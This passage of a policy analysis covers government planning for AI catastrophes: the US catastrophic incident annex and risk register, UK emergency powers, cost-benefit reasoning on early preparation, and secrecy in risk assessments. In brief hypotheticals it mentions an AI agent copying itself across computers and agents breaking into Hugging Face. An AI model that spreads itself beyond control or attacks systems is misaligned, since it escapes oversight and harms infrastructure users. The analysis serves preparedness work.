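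Planners have to assume that several kinds of infrastructure have failed, that state and local governments are largely unable to function, and that the armed forces can't help much because they are fighting or dealing with the disaster's effects. American disaster planning, by contrast, normally relies on local and state governments to respond first. The U.S. Code defines a catastrophic incident by its effects, such as severe disruption to the population or infrastructure, so the annex would apply to a long blackout whether a storm or an AI system caused it.

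PolicyRisk's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management* (2026), a guide to the law, describes the annex as what stops the programme from becoming "purely theoretical". But Congress set no deadline for writing it. FEMA must test the strategy in an exercise within a year of the annex being added, and the Secretary must report to Congress within a year of that exercise. If nobody adds the annex, neither deadline starts. Nearly four years after the law passed, DHS does not appear to have published an annex, though an unpublished one may exist.

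FEMA does hold a large national exercise every two years. The Congressional Research Service's *National Level Exercises* (2026) describes the 2024 exercise, about a hurricane in Hawaii, and the current one, about cyber attacks on infrastructure carried out with the help of an international terrorist group. It doesn't describe either as a test of the annex. The current exercise began in April 2026 and will end in 2027, and its subject would suit such a test. Even if FEMA uses it to test the annex, the public may not learn how well the strategy worked, because the government does not publish the results of these exercises.

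American catastrophe plans have gone out of date before. After Hurricane Katrina, Congress told FEMA to revise an older catastrophic incident annex and issue a supplement to it. GAO, Congress's auditor, found in 2013 that FEMA had done both but had not updated the supplement to match the new national response framework. In 2020, GAO found that FEMA had no formal system for tracking lessons from its exercises. According to the Congressional Research Service, DHS has since introduced one.

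Under the original Senate bill, a committee would have reported on whether plans to keep the government running were adequate for each catastrophic risk, according to *Senate Report 117-254*. Congress left this out of the required contents of the final report. Such a review would have been useful for AI, because officials can work from home during a pandemic but not if the computer networks have failed.

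### The national risk register and the ten-year cycle

On 18 March 2025, President Trump ordered officials to develop a National Risk Register by 13 November 2025. The register was meant to quantify "natural and malign risks" to national infrastructure, and its figures were meant to guide federal budgets, intelligence agencies, and state and private investment. It is unclear whether officials met the deadline.

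The order's wording doesn't clearly cover technological accidents. If an AI system shut down a power grid by mistake, the cause would be neither natural nor malign. Officials could stretch one of the categories to include it, but otherwise a document meant to direct spending would have no figure for the risk.

The other American document, the report on global catastrophic risk, isn't due again until December 2033. A ten-year interval is reasonable for supervolcanoes, because the chance of an eruption barely changes in that time, but it is far too long for AI, where the length of cyber tasks that models can complete has been doubling every few months.

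The law does not prevent the Secretary from reporting on AI sooner, and it requires the report to include proposals for assessing catastrophic risk "on an ongoing basis". According to Founders Pledge, which helped fund the host organisation, members of Congress met FEMA officials and RAND researchers in September 2024 to discuss how to implement the Act.

*Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (Egan, Michaels and Withers, 2025) suggests that the White House science office and the National Security Council lead a working group on AI and national security that would report regularly to Congress. This would provide more frequent reports without changing the ten-year cycle. An annual report could still miss a sudden change, so Congress could also require an update after a serious incident or when a new model exceeds a set level in government tests.

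### Emergency powers for an AI disaster

In September 2025 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, the British think tank that had objected to leaving AI out of the register, argued that ministers lacked the emergency powers they would need in an AI disaster. Britain's general emergency law, the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, lets ministers make regulations if an emergency is happening or about to happen, the need is urgent, and existing laws may not be enough. The regulations lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days in any case, though ministers can make new ones.

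A blackout caused by AI could qualify as an emergency, because the definition includes serious disruption to energy supplies. But the best time to act might be earlier, while an AI agent was copying itself to other computers and had not yet harmed anyone. Ministers might then struggle to show that an emergency was about to happen. British regulations would also be of limited use if the developer and its data centres were abroad.

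Ministers could use only the powers they already had in an incident as fast as the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, in which the attacking agents were in the company's systems for about three days. Parliament can pass laws quickly, but the Coronavirus Act still took six days in March 2020.

Giving ministers such powers in advance also carries risks. A minister acting on poor information could shut down a data centre that hospitals depend on. Ministers could also use powers over computer networks against political opponents. A law could reduce these dangers by requiring a judge's approval within a day or two and compensation for mistakes.

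The UK government included no new regulatory powers in its September 2026 pledges on autonomous AI. It has gone further on biology. It plans to prepare a draft All Pandemic Hazards Bill that ministers could use against any pandemic pathogen, and is considering legislation on the dual-use risks of AI in biology. Officials could draft a similar emergency bill for AI so that MPs could debate its limits before a crisis. The bill would still take days to pass, so it would help more with a long disruption than with a fast attack.

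### Preparing before the evidence arrives

In the RAND assessment, Willis and colleagues recommended that governments develop plans where the evidence is adequate. This makes sense for detailed plans. Officials can work out whom to evacuate before an asteroid strike because astronomers can estimate where and when it will hit, but an equally detailed plan for an AI catastrophe would be mostly guesswork.

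The Act that led to Willis and colleagues' assessment also requires the annex, so Congress had already asked for a response and recovery plan that would be useful in many AI disasters. Such planning can therefore apply to AI, although Willis and colleagues call it "not applicable." They may have meant only that nobody could write a plan specific to AI, a claim that is easier to defend.

Egan and colleagues at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argue that waiting for proof would be a mistake for many AI risks because safeguards take time to build. They also warn that a disaster could turn the public against AI, as Three Mile Island and Chernobyl did with nuclear power. Because they oppose policies based only on speculative fears, they favour preparations that would be useful in many situations, including contingency plans, practice exercises with AI companies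 and reviews after incidents. Founders Pledge funded their work too, so some of the advocacy for preparing early has the same funder.

Whether to wait for better evidence depends on how much harm the delay could cause. Suppose a programme to contain AI incidents would cost £30 million, and there is a 50% chance that the danger is real. If it is real, there is a 2% chance of a disaster each year. Research will establish whether the danger is real in two years.

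Waiting saves the £30 million if the danger turns out not to be real. The chance of that is 50%, so waiting saves £15 million on average. But it also delays protection by two years, and the chance of a disaster in that time is about 2%, allowing for the chance that there is no danger. If the programme would prevent £2 billion of damage, the delay costs about £40 million on average, so the minister should start now. If it would prevent only £500 million, the delay costs about £10 million, so the minister should wait.

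If the research took ten years instead of two, the average cost of waiting in the second case would rise to about £46 million, and the minister should start at once. This suggests a problem with planning only where the evidence is adequate. The case for cheap preparations now is stronger when good evidence is many years away, because the country would otherwise spend those years unprotected.

### Net risk

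The case for acting early is weaker when the action is to restrict a technology, because a restriction also prevents the technology's benefits. *Net risk* is the harm a technology adds minus the harm it prevents. The UK government reports that AI gives people cheaper access to the skills and knowledge for high-risk biological research, but also that a Cambridge team used AI to design a vaccine intended to work against whole families of viruses.

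Suppose a pandemic that would kill 840,000 people in Britain has a 2% chance each year, so the expected death toll is 16,800 a year. An AI tool helps scientists make vaccines sooner and cuts that toll by 1%, saving 168 lives a year on average. It also helps attackers, adding 50 expected deaths. Officials could leave the tool unrestricted, ban it, or limit it to approved researchers. Limiting it might keep 90% of the benefit and prevent 80% of the misuse.

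| Policy | Lives saved by better vaccines | Deaths added by misuse | Net lives saved each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 168 | 50 | 118 |
| Approved researchers only | 151 | 10 | 141 |
| Ban | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In this example the ban is the worst of the three, but an assessment that covered only misuse would make it look best. The British register has this weakness because it scores the harm from each risk but not the possible benefits of the technology behind it.

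The calculation can also overstate the case for the technology. If scientists would soon have another way to make the vaccine, the tool's only benefit is the time it saves. People who sell a technology have reasons to exaggerate its benefits, and a benefit that nobody has scored is hard to challenge. Averages can give the same weight to a small chance of a disaster that would ruin a country permanently and a larger chance of one it could recover from. A minister might reasonably give up some expected benefits to avoid the risk of permanent ruin.

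Restrictions may also be hard to pass. In early 2025, Romanosky and colleagues asked 24 American experts to rate 11 kinds of legal and policy measures for preventing catastrophic harm from AI. They rated mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions the least promising. The experts favored voluntary standards and incentives for finding and disclosing risks, and they thought comprehensive federal action unlikely within five to ten years.

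The experts judged whether each measure was both desirable and feasible, so a low rating doesn't mean a measure would fail if Congress passed it. They also answered more than a year before the Hugging Face break-in, which may have changed how much regulation politicians will support.

### What secrecy hides

Governments keep parts of their assessments secret because attackers could use them. A detailed entry for an attack on the water supply might reveal which pumping station was hardest to replace. A precise likelihood could show what an intelligence agency knew about a group and help the group find the informer. Assessments of accidents need less secrecy because accidents involve no attacker who could exploit the information, though a thief could still use a laboratory's plans.

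The UK government calls its approach to the 2026 register "transparent by default", but it leaves out some highly sensitive areas and withholds some of its work on biological security. Outsiders therefore can't check whether officials have overlooked a method of attack, whether the likelihoods fit the intelligence, or whether the country has enough protective equipment for the attacks it expects.

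Secret assessments can contain mistakes that a fresh reader would find. Outside reviewers of the American bioterrorism assessment, for example, found a mathematical error that DHS might otherwise have repeated in later editions.

Two British reviews in 2021 recommended making the system more open. *Preparing for Extreme Risks*, published in December by the House of Lords committee on risk assessment and planning, recommended that the government publish the classified assessment unless there was a security reason not to, and set up an Office for Preparedness and Resilience under a government chief risk officer. The Royal Academy of Engineering, which reviewed the assessment method for the Cabinet Office, called for longer timescales, more scenarios and more outside expertise.

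| Recommendation | What the government did |
|---|---|
| Look further ahead than two years | Adopted for accidents and natural hazards, which now have a five-year window, but not for attacks |
| Publish more of the classified assessment | Partly adopted, with some attacks still grouped or left out |
| Use several scenarios and study links between risks | Partly adopted, with eight linked scenarios in 2026 but only one for a pandemic |
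| Bring in more outside experts | Adopted through the panels that challenge each assessment |
| Set up a separate office under a chief risk officer | Not adopted; the Cabinet Office appointed a head of resilience instead |

The government was more willing to improve its assessment method than to give up control over it. Officials choose the experts on the panels, and departments make the final assessments. A chief risk officer outside those departments could have told ministers when a department had underestimated a risk it was responsible for.

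The government could get much of this benefit without publishing any secrets. It could give a few outside specialists security clearance, let them see the full assessment, and ask them to publish their conclusions about its methods. The public would still have to trust these reviewers about the evidence, but the reviewers would not be judging their own work.
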